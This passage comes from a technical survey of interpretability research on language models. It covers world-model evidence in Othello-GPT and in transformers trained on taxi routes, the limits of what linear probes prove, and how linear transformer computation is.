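The model doesn't always need that board, however. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which a probe could first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the correct legal moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared first. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simple rule such as "empty and next to an opposing disc" may be enough. Yet editing the board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with the average number of errors falling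 from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to use both a board and shortcuts, which is compatible with the weak versions of the two accounts.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also found that Othello-GPT is less reliable late in the game. The total probability it gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The much lower error rate of 0.01% is for its top choice only. They then added illegal moves to games and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. The probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could classify illegal moves by whether they used an occupied square, trapped no opposing discs or would have been legal only for the other player.

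It's less clear whether the model uses these distinctions. Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations to test this. The probes may also partly detect how improbable a move is, because this model gives illegal moves very low probabilities. A detector that used no labelled examples, only how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, was much weaker. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time, or 75% with the best of several ways of processing the activations.

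### Tests for a consistent world

Even if each local rule usually works, the rules together might not describe one consistent board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests of consistency that use only a model's outputs.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" first explains why checking that a model's next move is legal isn't enough to show that it tracks the board. Its example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full. A test has to look many moves ahead to show that the program isn't tracking the board.

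Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. In a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, two move sequences that lead to the same state allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after one sequence and illegal after the other. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. The researchers count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 1%.

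The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The model generates 30 continuations after one of them, and it passes only if it would also accept all 30 after the other. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states and has two scores:

recall = share of the continuations legal only after the first sequence that the model accepts only after the first

precision = share of the continuations the model accepts only after the first sequence that really are legal only after the first

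Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on about 140,000 championship games. They also had each model play out games in which they replaced some of its moves with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability. The table includes their results for three models trained on taxi routes.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid games or routes with 10% of moves replaced |
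|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 1% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 6% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 4% |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 100% |

The random-game model nearly always gave the same continuations for two routes to the same position, so its many local rules behave like a single board. The championship model did badly on this test, even though its top choice is a legal move about 95% of the time. It had far fewer games to learn from, and experts play only a narrow selection of the legal moves, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

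### Directions through Manhattan

The taxi models learned from routes through Manhattan, which Vafa and colleagues represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route is a sequence of tokens that gives the starting point, the destination, a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. The training data did not include a map. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and one from 91 million random routes.

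All three models did very well by the usual measures. Their top choice for the next turn was legal more than 99% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new trips were valid. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But all three did poorly on compression, and the two shortest-route models almost always failed when detours replaced 10% of their moves. The random-route model coped much better, and still produced valid routes 51% of the time when detours replaced 75% of its moves.

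Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. They generated thousands of routes, used real streets wherever possible, and added an imaginary street only when a route couldn't continue without one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over one another. As a control, they randomly corrupted valid routes at the model's error rate, and these routes produced a much tidier map. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map, rather than a correct one that it followed with a few mistakes.

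### The map inside the model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a highly accurate map in the activations of the same random-route model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. They identified the taxi's location on new routes by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections.

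That alone was not very surprising, since Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the model's location 99% of the time. A map must also show which streets connect the locations. To test for these connections, Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's vector to the activations, gave the model a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection vectors increased most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test, linear probes trained on some intersections predicted the correct next intersection from other intersections 89.2% of the time.

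They also showed that the model uses these locations. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the vector for its location, and added the vector for a different intersection, also one move from the destination but in another direction. The model then chose the correct move for the new location in 93% of cases. It did so in 8% of cases with the vectors of random intersections and never without an edit.

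The model tracks its location by carrying an estimate forward from move to move, like a belief state. On routes of about 30 moves, removing location information from the activations at earlier moves cut the accuracy of the location readout from 99.8% to 14.8%. Removing information about the earlier moves themselves hardly changed the accuracy.

To reach a destination, a taxi needs a bearing as well as a map and its location. Beckmann and colleagues found a pair of directions in the activations that represent the bearing of the destination. When they set this bearing to a chosen value, the taxi travelled that way, typically to within about 18 degrees. When they removed it, the share of distant destinations that the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of its moves were still legal. The model therefore uses partly separate mechanisms to represent the streets and to choose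 which way to go.

### How an accurate map can produce impossible routes

The model still makes illegal moves, and Beckmann and colleagues trace many of them to the way it stores the intersections. Its activations have 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 vectors can be at right angles to one another, but there are more than 4,500 intersections. The model uses superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The intersection vectors overlap more than necessary, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. The average angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees.

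Simple geometry shows why this is risky. Suppose the model represents the true intersection with strength w, and the vector for another intersection is at an angle θ to it. The activations then also register the other intersection with strength w·cos θ, so the true one leads by only

w · (1 − cos θ)

At 48 degrees, the lead is about a third of w. Beckmann and colleagues measured strengths of around 430 at points where the model had the right location, so the lead there was about 140. The typical noise along any one intersection's direction was about 50. In one common type of failure, the strength had dropped to 244, which reduced the lead to about 80. Because there are thousands of intersections, a little extra noise can make a wrong one exceed the right one. The model may then output a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real location.

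Most mix-ups are harmless. The model stores intersections close together if they have the same legal moves, so the ones it confuses most easily tend to allow the same moves. It can then use its record of recent locations to recover.

The model's serious failures are concentrated in situations that training rarely covered. To draw their map, Vafa and colleagues had the model generate routes between points a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in routes like those in training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of these longer routes, which Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. More than half of the failures came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, although the model spent only about 5% of its time in that situation. Detours led to similar situations more often, and with detours on most moves, 25.6% of routes contained an illegal move. The control in Vafa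 and colleagues' map experiment couldn't reproduce this concentration because its errors were spread at random.

Beckmann and colleagues also explain the poor compression score. They examined 146 pairs of routes in which both routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The activations gave the correct shared location for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Thirty continuations can contain more than 2,000 moves, and one rejected move is enough to fail the test.

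Interference between overlapping vectors doesn't explain all the failures. In 29% of the illegal moves on stress-test routes, the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one, so Beckmann and colleagues don't attribute these failures to superposition. When they boosted the vector for the correct location after every move, the share of stress-test routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The boost therefore prevented about two-thirds of the stress-test failures but only about a quarter of the failures under detours.

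### What behaviour can and cannot establish

Beckmann and colleagues overturn the conclusion about the random-route model's map, but not the evidence that legal moves are a poor test of a map. By their method, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the one with simulated traffic. Their street probes were right only 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. These models also make legal moves more than 99% of the time on familiar trips, so correct behaviour can coexist with a very poor map. (The method matters here too, because Vafa and colleagues' trained probes had identified the location more than 90% of the time in both models.)

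Conversely, the random-route model produced impossible routes despite an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a smaller model trained on random routes. Its map was about as good by most of their measures, but it made an illegal move on only 3.3% of stress-test routes, compared with 8.5% for the larger model. One can therefore infer little about the quality of a model's map from its number of errors without also knowing how reliably the model locates itself on that map.

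Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a model has recovered a world only if it accepts exactly the sequences that are valid there. The random-route model fails this test, whatever its activations contain. The test is the relevant one for a passenger who needs directions around a closed street. Engineers who want to predict the model's failures or repair it also need to know whether the fault is in its internal map or in how it uses that map.

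### From moves to ordinary text

These experiments prove that next-token training can lead a model to represent a situation it never observes and to rely on that representation for its predictions. They don't show how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text, because games and street maps are unusually favourable cases.

One reason is that a model trained on random legal moves can't do well without tracking something close to the full board, because the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability. In ordinary text, nearby words are enough to predict many tokens, and writers choose their words for a purpose. In both the Othello and Manhattan experiments, the less coherent models were trained on purposeful data: championship games and shortest routes. Ordinary text is far more varied than either, so it might not have the same effect.

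Researchers also don't know the true state behind most texts, which is why most tests of belief states are limited to toy processes. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their model's world has a finite number of states and fixed transitions, and leave open what a more complicated world would require.

The scale differs too. Othello-GPT uses about 25 million parameters for one game, and the larger taxi models use 1.5 billion for one street network, while a general language model has to fit many subjects into the same activations. That could make interference between features worse, but the taxi experiments can't show whether it does. Training on language also doesn't seem to give a model a representation of the board in advance. When Yuan and Søgaard trained their models on 20,000 random games, six of the seven made more illegal moves if they had first been trained on ordinary text.

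Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fully determined the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that it often gave different answers about whether a further clue was possible after reading two equivalent sets of clues. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 lacked a coherent world model. The Manhattan reanalysis suggests that the same answers could also come from a model that represents the seating correctly but uses that representation unreliably. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to examine and edit GPT-4's activations, which they could not do because OpenAI has not released its weights.

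## What can be decoded from activations, and what decoding proves

When a developer releases a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama-2 in 2023, anyone can record the model's activations and train probes on them. A successful probe shows that someone who already has the right answers for training can compute some quantity from the activations. It doesn't show that the model computed that quantity or uses it.

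### Training and testing a probe

The best-known example is a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. For each layer, this gives a table A with one row per place and one column per number in the activations (4,096 columns for the smallest model). A second table, Y, holds the true latitudes and longitudes. Training the probe means finding the weights W that minimise

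‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark then used the trained probe to predict the coordinates of places they had left out of training. R² on these places was 0.88 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.91 for the one with 70 billion. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better, so the information is encoded almost linearly.

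Gurnee and Tegmark also described how such a probe could mislead. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France" and another for "in Japan", but no representation of where those countries are. A probe could weight each direction by its country's latitude and place every town at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the probe's training data. To test this, they left one country at a time out of that data. On an error scale where guessing scores 0.5, the largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 on the missing countries. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction on the map but not in the right place, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

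*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to Llama-2, now an old model, with a probe that fits several smooth functions of a date or location instead of a single coordinate. Other recent work probes newer models for spatial relations within a particular problem. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that linear probes on models such as Qwen2.5-7B recovered positions and orientations best in the middle layers and much less well near the output. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) combined probes for object positions with interventions and concluded that language models encode space linearly.

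### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task that the model has not learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. To test a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. Learning these labels would not help a language model predict text, so a probe should be able to predict them only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

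On ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have done nearly as well by memorising words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Activations that make each word easy to identify also make its random label easy to look up, so accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe.

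Researchers have adapted the method to other shortcuts. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled coordinates among cities and compared the resulting errors with the real probe's. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels within each position, and the real probes did better in all 50 cases.

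### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe can pass a control task even if the input text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe's score with two others. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from a simple description of the input, without the model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Activations are computed from the input, so they can't contain more information about the target than the input does. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and

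U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. If U is zero or below, the probe's score is no evidence that the model adds anything to the simple description.

Garg first tried this on small transformers that combined simulated studies of the same effect. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer had to infer how much the true effect varied between them. When Garg switched to noisier studies, a probe's R² for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U was 0.78 before the switch and 0.82 after it, so the transformer recovered about the same share of what could be inferred from the data, even though less could be inferred from the noisier studies. The drop in R² alone could have been mistaken for a worse representation. Headroom can shrink because the simple description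 becomes sufficient, which raises the floor, or because the input becomes less informative, which lowers the ceiling.

Othello is a convenient test because the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. For the floor, Garg used a record of who had played on each square and when, ignoring all later changes of colour. A predictor with only this record labelled squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations scored 0.74, so

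U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

This probe did worse than a record that never flips a disc. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the floor was 0.81 and a linear probe scored 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score (calculated from unrounded scores). Adding the activations to the simple record raised a linear probe's accuracy by 18 percentage points for ownership and not at all for colour. The activations therefore contain the effects of the flips, in the ownership code that Nanda and colleagues had found.

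Garg's baseline for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates used only the spelling of each name, as counts of letter sequences two to four characters long. Spelling can reveal a lot, since some of the names were in forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which includes the state.

| Target | Floor (R²) | Llama-2 7B / 70B probe (R²) | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
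| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

For places worldwide and in the US, spelling accounts for more than half of the raw score, but the probes recover 63% to 77% of what remains. For New York City, spelling alone explains the score. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, because the largest model did noticeably better on New York City. Garg points out that the largest model might just make better use of borough names and numbers in the text.

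The percentages are approximate. Garg could not calculate the ceiling for these targets and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A better spelling-based predictor would raise the floor and lower U further.

### Truth and user attributes

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth or falsehood of a statement along a linear direction. Garg's baseline used only the words and letter sequences in each statement. It scored close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A probe trained and tested on those statements therefore provides very little evidence that the model represents truth.

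Probes that transfer to a different subject are better evidence. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, the wording-only predictor was at chance (0.49), while the published probes scored 0.97. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the predictor scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. Other transfers failed. In the model with 13 billion parameters, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly, presumably because it had learned something about the numbers and not about truth.

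Garg also examined probes that Chen and colleagues trained in 2024 to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chat model. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a predictor that used only the wording was 92% to 98% accurate, and the difference was within the margin of error for all four attributes. GPT-3.5 and a Llama-2 chat model had written the conversations while playing users with particular attributes, so the text contained many clues to those attributes. When Garg trained the wording-only predictor on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama-2 ones, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which shows that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style. The published scores are consistent with the chat model representing its user, but they don't establish that it does.

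### Word associations as a higher floor

Spelling is a weak baseline for geography because it can't reveal that Lyon is in France. A model could learn that from the words that appear near "Lyon" without forming anything like a map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well such associations predict coordinates and death years by training the same kind of probe on static embeddings such as word2vec's, which give each word one fixed vector. Averaging the vectors for the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years. Many ordinary words carry geographical clues. For example, the vectors for British spellings such as "organising" are closer to those for the names of places further east.

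Averaged word vectors are identical for two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, built from the words around links to each article and the articles it is linked with. These reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. If 0.79 is the floor, Llama-2 covers about half of the remaining distance to a perfect score under Garg's formula. For death years, the article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable. The comparison favours the article vectors in one respect, because each is already matched to the right place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify them from the name.

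A predictor can also score high on coordinates using only each place's country. Using the country's average position as the prediction gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the probes' predictions for the missing continent were worse than guessing the average, whichever vectors they used.

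Llama-2's activations do contain some information about where places are within a country. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a place's country could predict linearly and trained new probes on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2's typical error was also smaller, about 760 km compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors.

The same approach applies to claims about newer models. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues reported that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict a character's emotion in stories that never name it. Barenholtz used similar stories written by another model, covering 12 emotions, and averaged the static vectors of the words in each story. These averages identified the emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story that avoids the word "grief" still contains other words associated with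 grief. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that changing these activations affects the model's behaviour, and a comparison with static vectors can't address that evidence.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can store a property that its training task doesn't need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so knowing the tense couldn't help. Yet a probe on one of these networks identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' initial pretrained word embeddings.

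One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it from the model's activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, the early transformer Hewitt and Manning tested their structural probe on. Elazar's team trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from the edited activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

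In a version of the test where BERT could see the word it had to predict, its accuracy was 94% before any deletion. Removing information about broad parts of speech cut this to 62%, while the random deletions cut it only to 90%. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information left BERT's accuracy at 94%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

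Removal has problems too. Elazar and colleagues edited the activations just before the output, so BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Erasing a property can also erase a lot of other information. To remove grammatical relations, they had to delete 738 directions, and accuracy fell to 7%. Deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much harm, cutting accuracy to 12%.

A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into separate features. It compared the 100 features that best matched the probe with the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 were on both lists, although chance would give fewer than one. Deleting shared features changed up to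 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12%, 9% and 1%).

### Dates that a probe can read but the model may ignore

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found a much sharper separation. They gave models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" and trained linear probes to recover each date as a point on a yearly circle. In Gemma 2 2B, R² was 0.98 at the layer they edited and peaked at 0.996. Deleting the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, no more than deleting random directions did. They then searched the same layer for the four-dimensional subspace whose deletion would do the most damage. Deleting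 it cut accuracy from 42% to zero.

The angle between the probe's subspace and the damaging one averaged 88 degrees. For two random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, the average squared cosine of the angles between them is k/d. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so with k = 2 the expected angle is about

arccos √(2/2304) = 88.3°

The probe's subspace was therefore no closer to the damaging one than a random subspace would be. Almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, so the deletions are more informative than the angle between these two.

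Fadnavis and colleagues repeated the deletions in four Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Deleting the damaging subspace lowered performance by 42 to 51 percentage points, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 0.3. In Gemma 2 2B, the damage to answers about dates was more than 12 times the average damage on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars. Tests on single-digit addition and positions along a line gave similar results. In another check, a probe recovered dates from an untrained Pythia 1.4B with an R² of 0.956. That model could not have learned anything about dates, so a probe can get most of its score just from the date being in the prompt.

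These results show that a very accurate probe can find directions the model doesn't need. The researchers chose the damaging subspace only because deleting it did damage, so it isn't necessarily where the model stores dates. In Gemma 2 2B, they made the deletions at layer 1, where the features closest to that subspace responded to forms of "to be", so the subspace may carry the form of the question more than the dates. The model could also have other copies of the date. Standard methods for erasing a property did no harm either, but Fadnavis and colleagues limited them to four directions, far fewer than Elazar and colleagues usually had to delete.

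Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the suggestion by Fadnavis and colleagues that this separation is a general failure of probing. Moving its activations along the probe's directions changed its moves to fit the new board.

### Which claims survive

The evidence is strongest for Othello-GPT's representation of the board, because the ownership probe's accuracy is far above its baseline and edits to the activations show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The structural probe recovers parse trees far better than linking nearby words does, but that accuracy alone doesn't show that a model relies on those trees.

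Llama-2's activations contain more information about where places are than either spelling or fixed word associations provide. Much of this is knowledge of which country a place is in, so calling it a "map" is generous. The evidence doesn't support the claim about New York City, and word associations are enough to explain the death-year result. Release dates can be decoded much more accurately than spelling alone allows, though Barenholtz didn't test them against associations. There is a little evidence that Llama-2 uses this information. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity tracked release dates, and setting it to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book.

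The truth probes remain evidence of something more general than wording, at least where they transfer between subjects. Tiwari and colleagues' deletions suggest that a model uses part of what such a probe detects. The accuracy of the probes for user attributes and emotions is not evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

Without an intervention, a probe that clearly beats a good floor can show that the model has added information to the input and at which layer that information becomes easy to read. A probe that fails rules out only the format it tested for, as the colour and ownership probes for Othello show. Even with a large U, we can't tell which of the two accounts is right if the added information is a fixed fact about a name, because word statistics can supply such facts. Barenholtz recommends testing cases where the text contradicts the usual associations. If a story moves the Eiffel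 Tower to Rome, static vectors will still place it in Paris. A probe that placed it in Rome would be evidence that the model represents the situation in the story, and editing that location would test whether the rest of the story depends on it.

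## How linear the computation is

Linear probes work well on many models, but a linear readout only shows how a model stores a quantity. It doesn't show whether the model computes linearly, though people sometimes take it as a sign that transformers are mostly linear inside. In a linear computation, doubling the input doubles the output, and reversing the input's sign reverses the output's sign.

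### Where the nonlinearity is

Three parts of a transformer block are nonlinear. The first is the activation function, which the feed-forward layer applies to each number between two matrix multiplications. A common choice is Swish(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27, whereas a linear function would turn them into numbers of equal size.

Normalisation, which keeps the vectors at a manageable length, is also nonlinear. In simplified form it computes x/√var(x), where var(x) is the variance of the numbers in the vector x. Doubling x leaves the result unchanged, whereas a linear function would double it.

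Attention is partly linear. With the attention weights held fixed, it adds up transformed vectors, which is a linear operation. But the model computes those weights from the same vectors by multiplying pairs of them together and applying a softmax, and both steps are nonlinear.

The residual stream can look like an exception, because each layer simply adds its contribution to the running vector. After L layers the vector is

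h = h₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L

where h₀ is the embedding and each c is one layer's contribution. Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* asks what this sum is linear in. It is linear in the contributions, but each contribution is a nonlinear function of the ones before it. Suppose the running vector is a single number h and the next layer adds max(0, h − 1). If h is −2, adding 1 to it raises the final result by 1. If h is 0.5, the same edit raises the result by 1.5, because the next layer now adds 0.5 as well.

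Hewitt points out that a network without residual connections is linear in the same trivial sense, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee the success of steering, a popular technique in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Experiments show that steering often works, but researchers need to check each case. It may work because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that pass such additions along.

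The dependence between layers also limits how far one can simplify a model. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map that had about 3% as many parameters raised perplexity by 1.71, while replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. Errors added up, and each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks, so their linear approximations no longer fitted. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) measures how much of one layer's output a fixed linear map can capture. Even when that share is large, replacing several layers with linear maps can work poorly.

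### An exact linear map for one input

For a single text, however, one can find a linear map that reproduces the output of the entire network. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the fact that in many models every operation has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. Swish fits this pattern, with σ(x) as the part that depends on the input. Golden runs the model on a text and freezes the attention weights, the activation factors and the normalisation factors at the values they take. Everything left is linear, so the network reduces to one matrix per input token:

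y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the token embeddings and y is the vector from which the model computes its prediction. The relative error was below 10⁻¹³, little more than rounding error, for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covered more families and a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama, at lower numerical precision.

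Every matrix depends on the whole text, and the formula holds only for that text. In Swish, for example, the frozen factor at x = 2 is σ(2) = 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 gives the right answer, 1.76. At x = −2 the same factor gives −1.76, but the true value is −0.24. The factor is wrong even for small changes, since near x = 2 Swish rises by 1.09 for each unit of x, not by 0.88. Golden therefore calls the models "pointwise" linear and notes that the map fails even for inputs very close to the one it came from.

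A linear map can also easily be exact at one point, because for any function and any non-zero input, some matrix turns that input into the correct output. Squaring isn't linear, for example, but multiplying by 3 gives the correct square of 3.

Golden's matrices are more informative than arbitrary ones because they keep the attention weights and other factors that the model used. Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" as the most likely next word after "The bridge out of Marin is the". A few directions account for most of what each token's matrix does. The input directions resemble the embeddings of words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions point to candidates such as "most" and "first". The matrices therefore help show how the words of this text contribute to this prediction. They don't explain the nonlinear computation, in which the model arrives at these attention weights and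 factors for this text and different ones for another.

The result also does not favour either account of language models, because both kinds of predictor can be built mostly from matrices. A bigram predictor uses only the last word, and a single matrix turns that word into a list of probabilities. An ideal predictor for a hidden Markov model keeps track of the whole text, but it updates its belief state with one matrix per token, so its computation for any one text is a product of matrices and a rescaling.

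### The average path through the layers

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, looked for a linear description that would be roughly right for thousands of texts at once. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran them through a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. For each chunk they recorded the vector at the last token after every layer, which gives a path of 24 points. The paths formed a bundle that turned and stretched smoothly from layer to layer. If x(t) is the vector after layer t, their approximation for a point τ layers later is

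x(t + τ) ≈ R(t + τ) · Λ · R(t)ᵀ · x(t) + w

R(t) holds the main directions along which the bundle varies at layer t, and Λ stretches or shrinks the vector along each of them. The last term, w, is normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a variance that grows by about 20% per layer.

GPT-2 computes the final vector from the input without any randomness, so the noise stands for whatever the linear map misses, including the information that attention brings in from the other 49 tokens. The approximation was good in the sense that a linear classifier couldn't distinguish the predicted cloud of points from the real one. But the map could match the overall cloud and still be wrong about most individual points. Sarfati and colleagues think it unlikely that a linear map could replace a transformer layer.

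Their controls also suggest that much of the average path depends little on what a text is about. Strings of random tokens followed a similar path, though a linear classifier could tell them from *Walden* at every layer. In an untrained copy of GPT-2, the paths were nearly straight and parallel, and the noise no longer followed the same rule, so training produces this kind of movement.

### Straighter paths from word to word

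One can also hold the layer fixed and follow the activations from each word to the next. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the vectors at successive tokens in one layer. The step from one to the next is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

cₖ = arccos[ (vₖ₊₁ · vₖ) / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) ]

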